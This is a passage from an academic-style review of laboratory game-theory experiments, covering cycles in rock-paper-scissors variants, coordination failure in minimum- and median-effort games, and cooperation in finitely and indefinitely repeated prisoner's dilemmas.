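| Unstable, continuous slow | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.08 |
| Unstable, discrete mixed | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.70 |
| Unstable, discrete pure | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.71 |

Cason and colleagues conclude that the TASP predicts average play in the unstable games better than Nash equilibrium does. Counting the mirror-image game, observed play differed significantly from the Nash frequency in 11 of 15 cases, always in the direction of the TASP, and from the TASP frequency in only three. Payoffs were higher in the unstable game than in the stable one in all four conditions.

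Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Players overused Paper in the stable game too, where no polygon can explain it. The higher payoffs don't require cycles either, because draws pay well in the unstable game, so anything that bunches a group on one action raises its earnings. The highest average came in the discrete pure condition, where the cycles were faint. The mirror-image game again provides stronger evidence. In the continuous slow condition, its players used Rock 30.3% of the time and Paper 24.0%, while players of the original unstable game used Rock 22.8% and Paper 28.1%. The TASP predicts that swap, while Nash equilibrium predicts no difference.

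### Looking for cycles in ordinary rounds

Earlier experiments using the usual laboratory method, in which everyone chooses at once and then sees the result, had found little evidence of cycles. In an experiment published in 2010, Cason and colleagues added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three actions and nothing against itself. It is never the best response to any one action, but it is a safe choice when opponents mix evenly among the other three. In equilibrium, players choose Dumb half the time in both the stable and unstable versions of the game. In the unstable version, learners should settle into a cycle without Dumb, so researchers can tell from how often players choose it whether play is diverging from equilibrium.

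Groups of 12 students, rematched at random each round, played 80 rounds. Players chose Dumb 26% of the time in the unstable game with high stakes and between 37% and 42% of the time in the other three treatments. Learning theory predicts a difference in this direction, but 26% is far from zero, and that rate was rising over the session. The researchers also estimated how closely choices followed payoffs, and found that higher stakes did not make players follow them more closely. The estimates never came near the level at which the theory says cycles should start, and the choices of 20 of the 144 players were indistinguishable from random.

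In a study by Moshe Hoffman, Sigrid Suetens and colleagues, described by Cason and colleagues in 2012, groups of eight played 100 rounds of a three-action game, with each person playing against everyone else in the group. A loss cost 1 and a win paid 0.1, 1 or 3, depending on the treatment. The equilibrium is stable only when a win pays 3. Average play was close to equilibrium in all three treatments, and the groups' distance from it was about what sampling error would produce, except when a win paid 0.1. Hoffman and colleagues reported no cycles.

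When people play in fixed pairs, each pair's choices can cycle even if the group average does not, because different pairs will be at different points in the cycle. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, had 128 students in Montreal play 100 rounds in fixed pairs. Some played a stable game, in which one player wanted to match and the other to mismatch. Others played an unstable game, in which both players earned nothing if they chose the same action. Each player saw the full history of play and a running count of both players' choices, but not the other player's payoffs.

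Average play stopped moving after about 25 rounds and was close to equilibrium in every treatment. This is a lenient test for the unstable game, because its equilibrium is close to an even split, with the three actions chosen 28%, 33% and 39% of the time. Players with high stakes chose them 31%, 35% and 34% of the time, which is as close to an even split as to equilibrium.

The averages hide cycles in the players' choices. In the unstable game, players chose an action significantly more often when it was the best response to their opponent's last action than they did overall, in both halves of the session and at both levels of stakes. The same was true of most choices in the stable game, where such patterns should in theory fade. Higher stakes made cycling in the stable game stronger, contrary to theory. The researchers say that no theory captures the behaviour well.

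In *Eigenmanifold in Game*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from two earlier experiments, with six treatments in all, to look for cycles when players choose from a continuous range, such as a range of prices, instead of from three or four actions. They divided the range into 10 to 100 intervals and used a standard evolutionary model, in which actions that pay more than average become more common, to calculate how players should circulate between every pair of intervals. The calculated patterns were statistically significant predictors of the observed circulation in all 60 combinations of treatment and number of intervals.

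Those tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they count the flow between each pair of intervals as a separate observation when all the flows come from the same groups' play. The direction of movement is more persuasive. In one treatment, players mostly edged downwards through low positions and occasionally jumped up. In another, with a different value of one payoff parameter, they mostly edged upwards through high positions and dropped back to the middle. The model's main cycle predicted both directions before the researchers fitted any weights to the data.

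### What changes when players can move at any time

Cycles were clear in continuous time and faint in discrete rounds, possibly because players could adjust more often or because they had better information. Cason and colleagues leave open whether the heat map was essential. All four of their conditions had one, so a heat map alone does not produce clear cycles. But it refreshed five times a second in the continuous conditions, while in the discrete conditions it stayed fixed for nine seconds and showed the previous round's mix. Testing continuous choice without a heat map would separate the two explanations.

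The two continuous conditions had the same screen and differed only in how fast a player's mixture moved, so comparing them isolates one aspect of speed. Groups cycled more than twice as often and strayed further from equilibrium when adjustment was instant than when it was slower.

It has the opposite effect on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that Dresher and Flood's pair played. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, paired subjects anonymously for 60-second periods in which they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. Payoffs accumulated second by second, and players met a new partner in each of the 32 to 36 periods. Across four sets of payoffs, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases.

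They then limited how often players could move. With one move per period, cooperation was close to zero, and with eight it was less than half the continuous rate. In further sessions with varying numbers of moves, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the interval between moves got shorter, approaching the continuous level at one move per second.

Friedman and Oprea interpret this as support for theories in which the ability to respond quickly makes cooperation stable and defection unstable. The payoffs from the earlier example (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 when only one defects) show how this can work. Suppose one player defects, and the partner notices and defects from the next move on. The defector gains 2 for one move and then loses 2 on every remaining move, so defecting is profitable only at the very end. The partner, reacting one move late, earns 0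 instead of 1 for that move. The partner loses a whole period's earnings this way if the period has only one move, an eighth of them if it has eight, and a sixtieth with one move per second. Quick responses therefore reduce both the reward for defecting first and the risk of trusting someone who does.

The argument that players who know the last round should defect from the start applies equally to 60 moves and to eight, so it predicts no cooperation at either pace. Friedman and Oprea instead found that cooperation rose steadily with the number of moves, which fits an explanation based on the size of the temptation to defect much better. Because they varied the number of moves, their result is also the strongest evidence in this section that pace itself changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how people cooperate in rounds of ordinary length.

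A faster pace helps less when partners need to take turns. Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*, compared continuous and discrete time in two games with more than one equilibrium. In a stag hunt, one equilibrium pays both players more but is riskier to aim for. In battle of the sexes, players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Pairs coordinated better in continuous time in both games, and in the stag hunt they reached the better-paying equilibrium more often.

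In battle of the sexes, pairs playing in rounds often alternated between the two equilibria, which is fair and easy to arrange when each turn lasts one round. In continuous time, pairs reached one of the equilibria sooner, but then had to work out how long each turn should last as well as whose turn it was. Their turn-taking was less stable, and the player who was doing worse forced most of the changes.

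In matching pennies games, which have a mixed equilibrium, Zhao found that equilibrium predicted play better when each player faced the average of a whole group than when players met in random pairs. But in many treatments, a 50-50 split predicted choices better than any equilibrium concept.

### What changes when the screen shows more

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) varied the feedback instead. They tested whether pairs would reach a correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash in which the players' choices can depend on each other. The cycles in Engle-Warnick and Hopkins's unstable game come close to a correlated equilibrium. Players who take turns responding to each other never choose the same action at the same time, so they avoid the outcomes that pay nothing. If they spent equal time on the other six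 outcomes, each would earn about 248 per round, compared with 163 in the Nash equilibrium.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that players can reach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator to coordinate them, using a rule based on regret. Each player compares what the current action has earned with what another action would have earned in the same rounds, and switches with a probability that rises with the difference. Friedman and colleagues showed one group of players this comparison on screen, with a bar for each action showing what they would have earned by choosing it in place of their current one. Another group saw bars showing what each action had earned on average. Some players also saw their own payoff table and their partner's choices.

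The 274 subjects played online in rounds of four to eight seconds, not in continuous time. They kept the same partner for each 50-round game and then changed partners. The results below come from the last 30 rounds of each game.

One of the games was a version of rock-paper-scissors by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial. Both players earn nothing if they choose the same action, and otherwise one earns 100 and the other 200. In the only Nash equilibrium, players choose the same action a third of the time. Without any signal or conversation, the subjects did so in only 15% to 22% of rounds, and least often when the bars showed what they would have earned from other actions. In the treatment with those bars and no other information, 43% of pairs had average payoffs that a correlated equilibrium could produce, though such payoffs make up only 11% of those possible in the game.

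The other game was chicken, where players earn 500 each if both yield and 100 each if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player earns 200 and the other earns 600. Here the bars had a large effect. Without the payoff table, players who saw what they would have earned spent 85% of rounds with one yielding and the other standing firm, which is a Nash equilibrium. Players who saw only past averages spent 49% of rounds that way and 39% with both yielding. This may be because, when both players yield, the bar for standing firm shows 600 against the 500 they are getting, so they keep seeing a reason to stop yielding.

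When players could also see their payoffs and their partner's choices, the same bars no longer had this effect. Both players yielded in 58% of rounds, compared with 7% without that information. This information probably let them see that yielding together was better for both. These players also had six to eight seconds per round, while the others had four, so the slower pace may explain part of the difference.

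## When a game has several equilibria, which one does a group reach?

When a game has several equilibria, Nash equilibrium alone does not predict which one a group will reach. In the game of chicken, for example, the information on players' screens affected which outcome they settled on. Experimenters study this problem mostly with coordination games, in which every player does best by matching the others and some matches pay everyone more than other matches. Economists call it coordination failure when a group ends up in one equilibrium when all its members would have preferred another.

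### The minimum-effort game

The effort game in which fixed pairs climbed to the top while strangers did not comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. In each round, a student's earnings in dollars were:

0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

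| Own effort | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **4** | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort, a student who goes one level higher pays 10 cents more and gains nothing, because the minimum doesn't change. A student who goes one level lower saves 10 cents but loses 20 because the minimum falls. Nobody gains by moving alone, so each of the seven shared effort levels is an equilibrium. Everyone earns $1.30 a round when all choose 7, and $0.70 when all choose 1. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) compares the game to a faculty meeting that can't start until the last member arrives. Everyone would like it to start on time, but nobody wants to wait.

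The large groups had 14 to 16 members, who learned only the group's minimum after each round. In the first round, 31% of the students chose effort 7 and 2% chose effort 1. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that by the tenth round 72% were choosing effort 1, the most common choice in every group.

The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% immediately chose effort 7, the highest level, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% were at effort 1 within five rounds. This drop was faster than the first one, even though the group had just spent several rounds at the highest level.

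### The median-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil changed one feature of their game in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). Pay now depended on the median effort in a group of nine, the fifth highest, instead of the lowest. In the main version, a student earned $0.10 × median + $0.60, minus $0.05 times the squared distance between the student's effort and the median. The seven equilibria still pay each student from $0.70, when everyone chooses 1, to $1.30, when everyone chooses 7.

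Within five or ten rounds, every group converged completely on its first-round median, with three minor exceptions. That median varied from group to group and was usually below 7. All six groups in the main version ended in an inefficient equilibrium.

In the median game, the equilibrium a group reaches depends on early accidents that the rules do not determine, which economists call path dependence. Once a group has settled at 4, a student who tries 7 alone earns 55 cents instead of a dollar and does not change the median. The large groups in the minimum-effort game also started in different places, but effort fell in all of them.

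### Why one doubtful partner is enough

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria for choosing among equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In both effort games, this is the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7. Roughly, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its actions are best responses to a wider range of beliefs about what the other players will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

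Suppose a student is choosing between effort 7 and effort 1 and thinks the others are choosing between the same two levels. Effort 1 pays $0.70 whatever the others do. Effort 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else chooses 7 and $0.10 if anyone chooses 1. Effort 7 therefore pays more on average only if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half.

Suppose that the student is in a group of sixteen, is certain that fourteen of the fifteen others will choose 7, and gives the last one a 40% chance of doing so. Effort 7 then earns 0.4 × 1.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = $0.58 on average, less than the sure $0.70. One such partner would lower the average just as much in a pair, but in a group of sixteen any of the fifteen others could be that person. Even mild doubts about each person add up quickly. The next table shows what effort 7 earns on average if the others decide independently.

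| Chance that each other player chooses 7 | In a pair | In a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1.29 | $1.13 |
| 95% | $1.24 | $0.66 |
| 90% | $1.18 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.70 | $0.10 |

In the large group, effort 7 is worth choosing only if each of the others is at least 95.5% likely to choose it. In a pair, the threshold is 50%, where the two efforts earn the same, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. This fits the lack of a trend in the rematched pairs' efforts. In an experiment with 718 people aged 9 to 18, Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024), in *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, found that smaller groups chose the efficient option more often, but found no robust effect of age.

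Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts well on its own. Crawford compared both with the first-round choices in the 1990 experiment, where random guessing among the seven efforts would be right 14% of the time. In the large groups, payoff dominance was right for 31% of the students, and risk dominance, which predicts that everyone chooses an effort of 1, was right for 2%. By the last round in these groups, risk dominance was much more accurate than it had been in the first, and well ahead of payoff dominance.

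*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (2020) pools earlier stag-hunt experiments with a new one. In these two-player games, people chose the efficient action more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose it. The range of beliefs about the other player's choice that favour the efficient action was a better guide, and more people chose that action as the range widened.

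### How small doubts drag a large group down

The fall to effort 1 is puzzling, because all-7 is an equilibrium that everyone prefers and nobody has a reason to leave. Crawford's explanation combines the beliefs that people bring to the first round with the way they adjust afterwards. In a simplified form of his model, each player's next effort is

β × (last minimum or median) + (1 − β) × (own last effort) + a random shock

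where β is between 0 and 1 and measures how far players move towards the number the experimenter has just announced. The shock represents differences between people who have seen the same history and interpret it differently. As players get better at predicting each other, the shocks shrink towards zero, and the group locks in on whichever equilibrium it has reached by then.

In a large minimum-effort group, shocks tend to lower the minimum. It falls if one person drops below it, but rises only if everyone at the minimum moves up in the same round and nobody else drops to it. If fourteen players are above the minimum and each has an independent 5% chance of dropping below it, there is a 51% chance that at least one will. At 8% each, the chance is 69%. Across groups in the first ten rounds of the experiment, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it could, or 69%. Including the rounds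 after the cost of effort was restored, it rose in one round out of 102.

One stray choice hardly changes the median of nine people's choices, and shocks in opposite directions tend to cancel out, so the median stays near its first value. In a fixed pair, a player who chose the minimum effort may well have been the only one to do so, so they have a reason to raise their effort.

This account explains three different results with one mechanism, but it has limits. Crawford estimated the size of the shocks from the same experiments, and the model takes the first round's choices as given. Its predictions are also only probabilistic, so a large group that learned fast enough could in principle lock in above effort 1, though the shocks didn't die out that quickly in any of these groups.

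### Changing the cost of effort

Theories in which players best-respond to one another imply that the cost of effort shouldn't matter, as long as raising the minimum effort by one unit is worth more than it costs. At any such cost, the best response is to match the lowest effort among the other players, and the equilibria are the same. *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) tested this with six groups of ten students. The students played ten rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time, and chose any effort between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the two efforts, in cents, minus a cost c for every unit of their own effort.

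Average efforts started near the middle of the range in all six sessions. By the fifth round, the sessions with low costs had separated from those with high costs. The table gives the average effort in the last three rounds.

| Cost per unit of effort | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 151 | 166 | 159 | 159 |
| 0.75 | 131 | 112 | 135 | 126 |

The value of c determines how much a player loses by choosing a different number from the partner. Going one unit above the partner loses c, and going one unit below loses 1 − c. At a cost of 0.25, a player therefore loses three times as much by being too low as by being too high, and at 0.75 the reverse is true. Players who are unsure what their partners will choose drift towards the mistake with the smaller loss. Goeree and Holt fitted a logit model, in which people make mistakes less often when the losses are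 larger, and it gave averages of 154 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. The model did not explain why sessions with the same cost differed. The high-cost session that ended at 112 was already lower than the other two in its first three rounds, which looks like path dependence.

For larger groups, Goeree and Holt multiply the cost of effort by the number of players. Their rule predicts high effort when the product is below 1 and low effort when it is above 1. In the Texas experiment, effort cost half of what an extra unit of the minimum was worth, so the product was exactly 1 for pairs and 7 or 8 for the large groups. The rule also worked in groups of three. At a cost of 0.1, efforts rose to the top of the range and stayed there after round seven. At a cost of 0.5, which had produced no trend in pairs, efforts fell. But each cost had only one session of twelve students.

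Goeree and Holt also ran a median game with groups of three. All sessions started at about the same effort, but the final average effort was 157 when the cost of effort was 0.1, 136 and 138 when it was 0.4, and 113 when it was 0.6. In the Texas experiment, by contrast, the median never moved in any of the twelve median-game sessions. Goeree and Holt suspect that the squared penalty in the Texas game kept people close to the median. Their own players also changed partners each round, so no group had a past median to return to. Path dependence as strong as in the 1991 experiment may therefore need a fixed group or a heavy penalty for straying from the median.

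In a version that students played only once, the cost of effort affected their choices even though they had no chance to learn. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports that players chose 170 when effort cost 0.1, and about half of them chose 110 when it cost 0.9. The paper explains the switch by regret, which is how much less a player earns than the best reply to the partner would have earned. If c is the cost per unit of effort, a player who chooses effort e has a regret of c(e − 110) if the partner chooses 110, and (1 − c)(170 − e) if the partner chooses 170. The effort that minimises the larger of these two amounts is 164 at the low cost and 116 at the high cost.

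### Helping a new group start well

If first-round beliefs matter as much as Crawford argues, a group should do better when its members have some reason to trust one another from the start, and an auction can give them one. In a 1993 experiment that Crawford describes, 18 students bid in every round for nine places in the median game, and everyone learned the price before choosing an effort. Within three to five rounds, everyone was choosing 7 in all eight groups, whereas all six groups without an auction had ended up with worse outcomes.

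The price gave the bidders confidence. If everyone chooses 6, each player earns $1.20, so a student who pays $1.25 for a place can earn the money back only if the median is 7, and the other winners can work that out. An auction also selects the most optimistic bidders, but Crawford argues that this alone would not have produced such good results. A few low choices need not lower the median, though, so an auction might help less in a game where payoffs depend on the group's lowest choice.

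Talking can also shape expectations, but its effect depends on what has happened before. In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) gave groups a leader who either suggested an effort level or chose one first for the others to see. Both kinds of leader raised effort somewhat in new groups. Neither could get groups with a history of low effort to coordinate on higher effort, because some members did not follow. *One-shot exogenous interventions increase subsequent coordination in Denmark, Spain and Ghana* (2017) found that a single instruction from outside the group improved play in later rounds.

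Starting small can also help a group sustain high effort. Roberto Weber found in 2006 that groups that started small and slowly added members could grow large with effort still high, while groups that started large did not sustain high effort. His newcomers knew the group's history, which seems to matter. *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles* (2013) reports an experiment in which some members of four-person groups were replaced partway through. The newcomers' arrival damaged trust and coordination, and information about past performance reduced the damage only if both old and new members had it.

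Experimenters can also raise the stakes slowly. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), each member of a group either contributed a fixed amount or kept it, and contributors got double their money back if everyone contributed and nothing otherwise. Groups whose required amount rose in steps were more successful at the highest amount than groups that started there or jumped to it after a few rounds at a low amount. While the amounts are small, a player let down by the others loses little by trying again.

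Most of these groups could not choose their members. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* (2021) reports more efficient play when people choose whom they interact with. A careful player can then leave an unreliable partner instead of having to match that partner's effort. Choosing partners helps partly by changing the game, because an excluded player's effort no longer counts towards anyone's minimum.

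### Getting a stuck group out

A larger reward for coordinating can move a group that has settled on low effort. In Brandts and Cooper (2006), *A Change Would Do You Good*, students played employees of a firm, and their pay depended on the lowest effort among them. The reward for coordinating was low at first, and play typically converged on an inefficient outcome. Raising the reward improved coordination, but a large increase worked no better than a small one. When the experimenters cut the reward, groups that had reached higher effort mostly stayed there.

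Coordination in the Texas groups, by contrast, had collapsed as soon as effort cost money again. A likely reason is that choosing 7 carried no risk while effort was free, so it gave the students no evidence about what the others would do once effort cost money. Brandts and Cooper's employees had been taking a risk on one another throughout. If that is right, a temporary bonus should leave high effort somewhat risky. Group size may also explain part of the difference.

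The evidence that extra time helps is weaker. Berninghaus and Ehrhart reported in 1998 that one of six groups reached the best equilibrium in games of 10 rounds, three of six in games of 30 and five of six in games of 90. They kept total pay constant, so longer games had lower stakes per round. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, separated the effects of game length and stakes by assigning 78 groups of four in Copenhagen to 10 or 50 rounds, at low stakes or stakes five times higher.

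Only 7 of the 78 groups ended at the best equilibrium: 3 of 38 after 10 rounds and 4 of 40 after 50. Stakes also made no clear difference, with 4 of 36 groups succeeding at low stakes and 3 of 42 at high stakes. The experiment had a better than 94% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Berninghaus and Ehrhart found with only six groups per condition. First-round effort in Copenhagen averaged about 5, but the lowest effort in a group averaged between 2.5 and 2.8, and players above the minimum then lowered their effort to match it. Effort jumped whenever the experimenters restarted the game, then fell again within a few rounds.

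The Copenhagen game was also hard. Earlier Danish subjects had coordinated unusually well, so Gärtner and colleagues made the benefit smaller relative to the cost. Choosing 7 was a better bet than choosing 1 only if the chance that all three other players would choose 7 was above two-thirds, compared with one half in Texas. More rounds might still help in an easier game.

Letting players move at any moment, known as continuous time, has had mixed results. Zhao's pairs coordinated better in a stag hunt under this condition, but Gärtner and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Leng and others in which players of the minimum-effort game did not coordinate efficiently. When one player in a pair raises effort, the partner can reward it by quickly doing the same. In a larger group, the player who goes first pays for the extra effort and gains nothing from it until the slowest member responds.

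## Do partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma end at mutual defection?

In a coordination game, a player who trusts the others does best by matching them, but in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more even if the partner is certain to cooperate. Many experiments have used the payoffs below, in points. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares results for three versions, in which R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 32, 40 or 48.

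| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

What theory predicts for repeated play depends on whether the partners know when it will end.

### When both partners know the last round

If partners know which round is the last, reasoning back from it shows that the only equilibrium path is to defect in every round. People cooperate in such games anyway, and experimenters disagreed about whether they learn to stop. Selten and Stoecker (1986) reported that mutual defection set in earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller (1993) reported that the first defection came later. To find out why the results differed, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In the new experiment, students at New York University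 played 20 or 30 repeated games, called matches, each with one partner and lasting four or eight rounds. The payoffs were either "easy" or "difficult", and the difficult version had a bigger temptation to defect and a bigger loss for a lone cooperator.

In the eight-round matches with easy payoffs, cooperation soon became rare in the last round, then declined in round seven, and later in round six. Over the same matches, cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90%.

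Embrey and colleagues explain both trends by the spread of threshold strategies. A player with a threshold strategy cooperates until a chosen round, unless the partner defects first, and then defects for the rest of the match. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. In the first match of every experiment with eight or more rounds, fewer than half of the players' choices fitted a threshold strategy. By the last match, more than 75% did in all but one treatment. As players stop switching, they defect less in the early rounds, so cooperation there rises even as their thresholds move earlier. Among pairs with no defection in round one, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten matches.

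This is unravelling, but it is slow because of the payoffs. Suppose R is 40 and a match has eight rounds. Against a partner who plans to defect from round eight, a player who defects from round seven instead of round eight gains 10 points on a total of about 300. Against a partner who would have cooperated to the end, the same change loses 15 points. Defecting from round seven is therefore better only when more than 60% of partners plan to defect in round eight, and players need many matches to find that out.

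A common explanation for cooperation in long matches is that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this using a break-even chance, which compares two rules: always defect, and grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good. The break-even chance is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger at which both rules earn the same. A longer match lowers it because there are more rounds of cooperation to gain from, while a player who trusts the wrong partner still loses in only one round.

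| Payoffs | Rounds | Break-even chance | Cooperation in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | falls to about 20% |
| Difficult | 8 | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 4 | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | rises to nearly 90% |

The games in the two middle rows require different numbers of reasoning steps, but people cooperated about equally often in both. Match length therefore seems to matter mainly because it changes how much cooperation is worth. Friedman and Oprea's finding that cooperation rises with the number of moves is consistent with this.

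The researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 matches to see where play was heading. Cooperation in round one soon fell below 10% in three of the four treatments. With easy payoffs and eight rounds, it stayed above 80% for a very long time, though it was still declining. When the simulated students from that treatment played with the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 matches, so the payoffs explain the difference better than differences between the students do. But the simulation extrapolates from at most 30 matches, and unravelling could stop before it reaches round one.

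*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) showed that rational players may cooperate if they are unsure about a partner's options, motives or behaviour. A few genuine cooperators could then sustain cooperation among everyone else. However, when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster.

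### When the match could always go on

To remove the last round, experimenters tell players that after each round there is a fixed probability d of another. Grim trigger can then sustain cooperation if the R − 25 that cooperating adds in each of an expected 1/(1 − d) rounds is worth at least the single gain of 25 from defecting at once:

(R − 25)/(1 − d) ≥ 25

With R at 32, this requires d to be at least 0.72. With R at 40, 0.4 is enough.

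The condition assumes that the partner is sure to play grim trigger. A player who cooperates with someone who always defects gets 12 instead of 25 in the first round, a loss of 13. If the partner is equally likely to follow either rule, cooperating is worthwhile only if the gain from a grim-trigger partner covers that loss, so the right-hand side of the condition rises from 25 to 38. This is the risk-dominance test from the coordination games. The required d becomes 0.82 when R is 32 and 0.61 when R is 40. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last choice, earns the same totals as grim trigger against these two rules, so the arithmetic doesn't change.

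At d = 0.75, the expected totals for a whole match are:

| Player's rule | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger, R = 32** | 128 | 87 |
| **Grim trigger, R = 40** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

With R at 32, cooperation is an equilibrium, but it earns a player 3 points more than defection if the partner cooperates and 13 points less if the partner defects. To break even, the player needs a 13/16 chance, or 81%, that the partner will cooperate. With R at 40, the gain is 35 points and the break-even chance is 27%.

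People respond to this difference. The next table shows the break-even chance and the share of cooperative choices across all rounds and matches in the human experiments that Kasberger and colleagues use.

| d | R | Can be an equilibrium? | Worth the risk at 50-50? | Break-even chance | People cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No | No | none | 8% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | No | 81% | 19% |
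| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | No | 72% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 38% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 27% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 32 | Yes | Yes | 22% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 9% | about 80% |

Cooperation rises as the break-even chance falls, except in the row with d at 0.9 and R at 32. Mutual cooperation there earns only 7 points more than mutual defection, which may discourage people from cooperating even when the match is likely to be long.

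Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked both conditions against the share of players who cooperated in round one of a match. Their data covered 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, pooled from 15 papers.

| Type of game | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
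| Not worth the risk at 50-50 | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Worth the risk at 50-50 | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Beginners play all the games in much the same way. With experience, people learn to defect where cooperation isn't worthwhile, and on average they keep cooperating where it is. Only 1,030 people played a fifteenth match, so the last column covers a narrower set of experiments.

This also explains why the earliest studies found such a small effect of d. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had each subject play one match per treatment, against a programmed opponent. Raising d from 0.105 to 0.895 increased cooperation in round one from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that this change in d would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in a first match and 61 in a fifteenth.

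Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee cooperation. In two of the pooled games, d was 0.875 and cooperation was worth the risk at 50-50 odds. By the seventh match, 86% of players in one game cooperated in round one, compared with about a third in the other, where a player who cooperated alone lost three and a half times what mutual cooperation gained. When cooperation is an equilibrium but fails the stricter test, people cooperate about as rarely as in games played once.

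A game that students played in Engle-Warnick's *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (2007) fits that pattern. Mutual cooperation paid 90 Canadian cents each and mutual defection 60, while a lone defector took 180 and left the partner nothing. He set d at 0.8, above the 0.75 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium but below the 0.83 that the stricter test requires. Defection became more common over 20 matches.

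The random ending itself seems to matter. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* included fixed-length matches as controls and found more cooperation when the ending was random, even though the expected length was the same. A related experiment, in which groups contributed to a public good, found no such difference in average contributions.

### Fixed rules or weighted coins

Whether a pair ends at mutual cooperation or mutual defection depends on how each partner responds to a defection. Researchers see the responses but have to infer the strategies behind them. They usually list candidate strategies, assume that each person follows one of them with occasional slips, and estimate the share of people using each strategy by finding the shares that make the recorded choices most likely.

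When researchers fit only pure strategies to the data, most people appear to use tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect. But *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) points out that the results depend heavily on which strategies researchers include. From the same treatment of one experiment, one research team estimated that 55% of subjects played tit-for-tat, while Yves Breitmoser estimated that 90% played a mixed strategy called semi-grim.

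A semi-grim player nearly always cooperates after mutual cooperation and rarely does so after mutual defection. If only one partner defected, the player randomises, with the same probability of cooperating whoever the defector was. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018), in *God Does Not Play Dice, but Do We?*, looked for this pattern in almost 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments. In the second halves of the sessions, people cooperated as follows:

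| What happened in the previous round | Cooperated next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 97% |
| Only the partner defected | 33% |
| Only the player defected | 38% |
| Both defected | 4% |

Pure strategies do not easily explain the 33%, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect all require defection after a partner's defection. Even the best-fitting mixture of ten pure strategies predicted only 21%. Backhaus and Breitmoser then searched up to 1,044 combinations of pure strategies, and none fit better than semi-grim.

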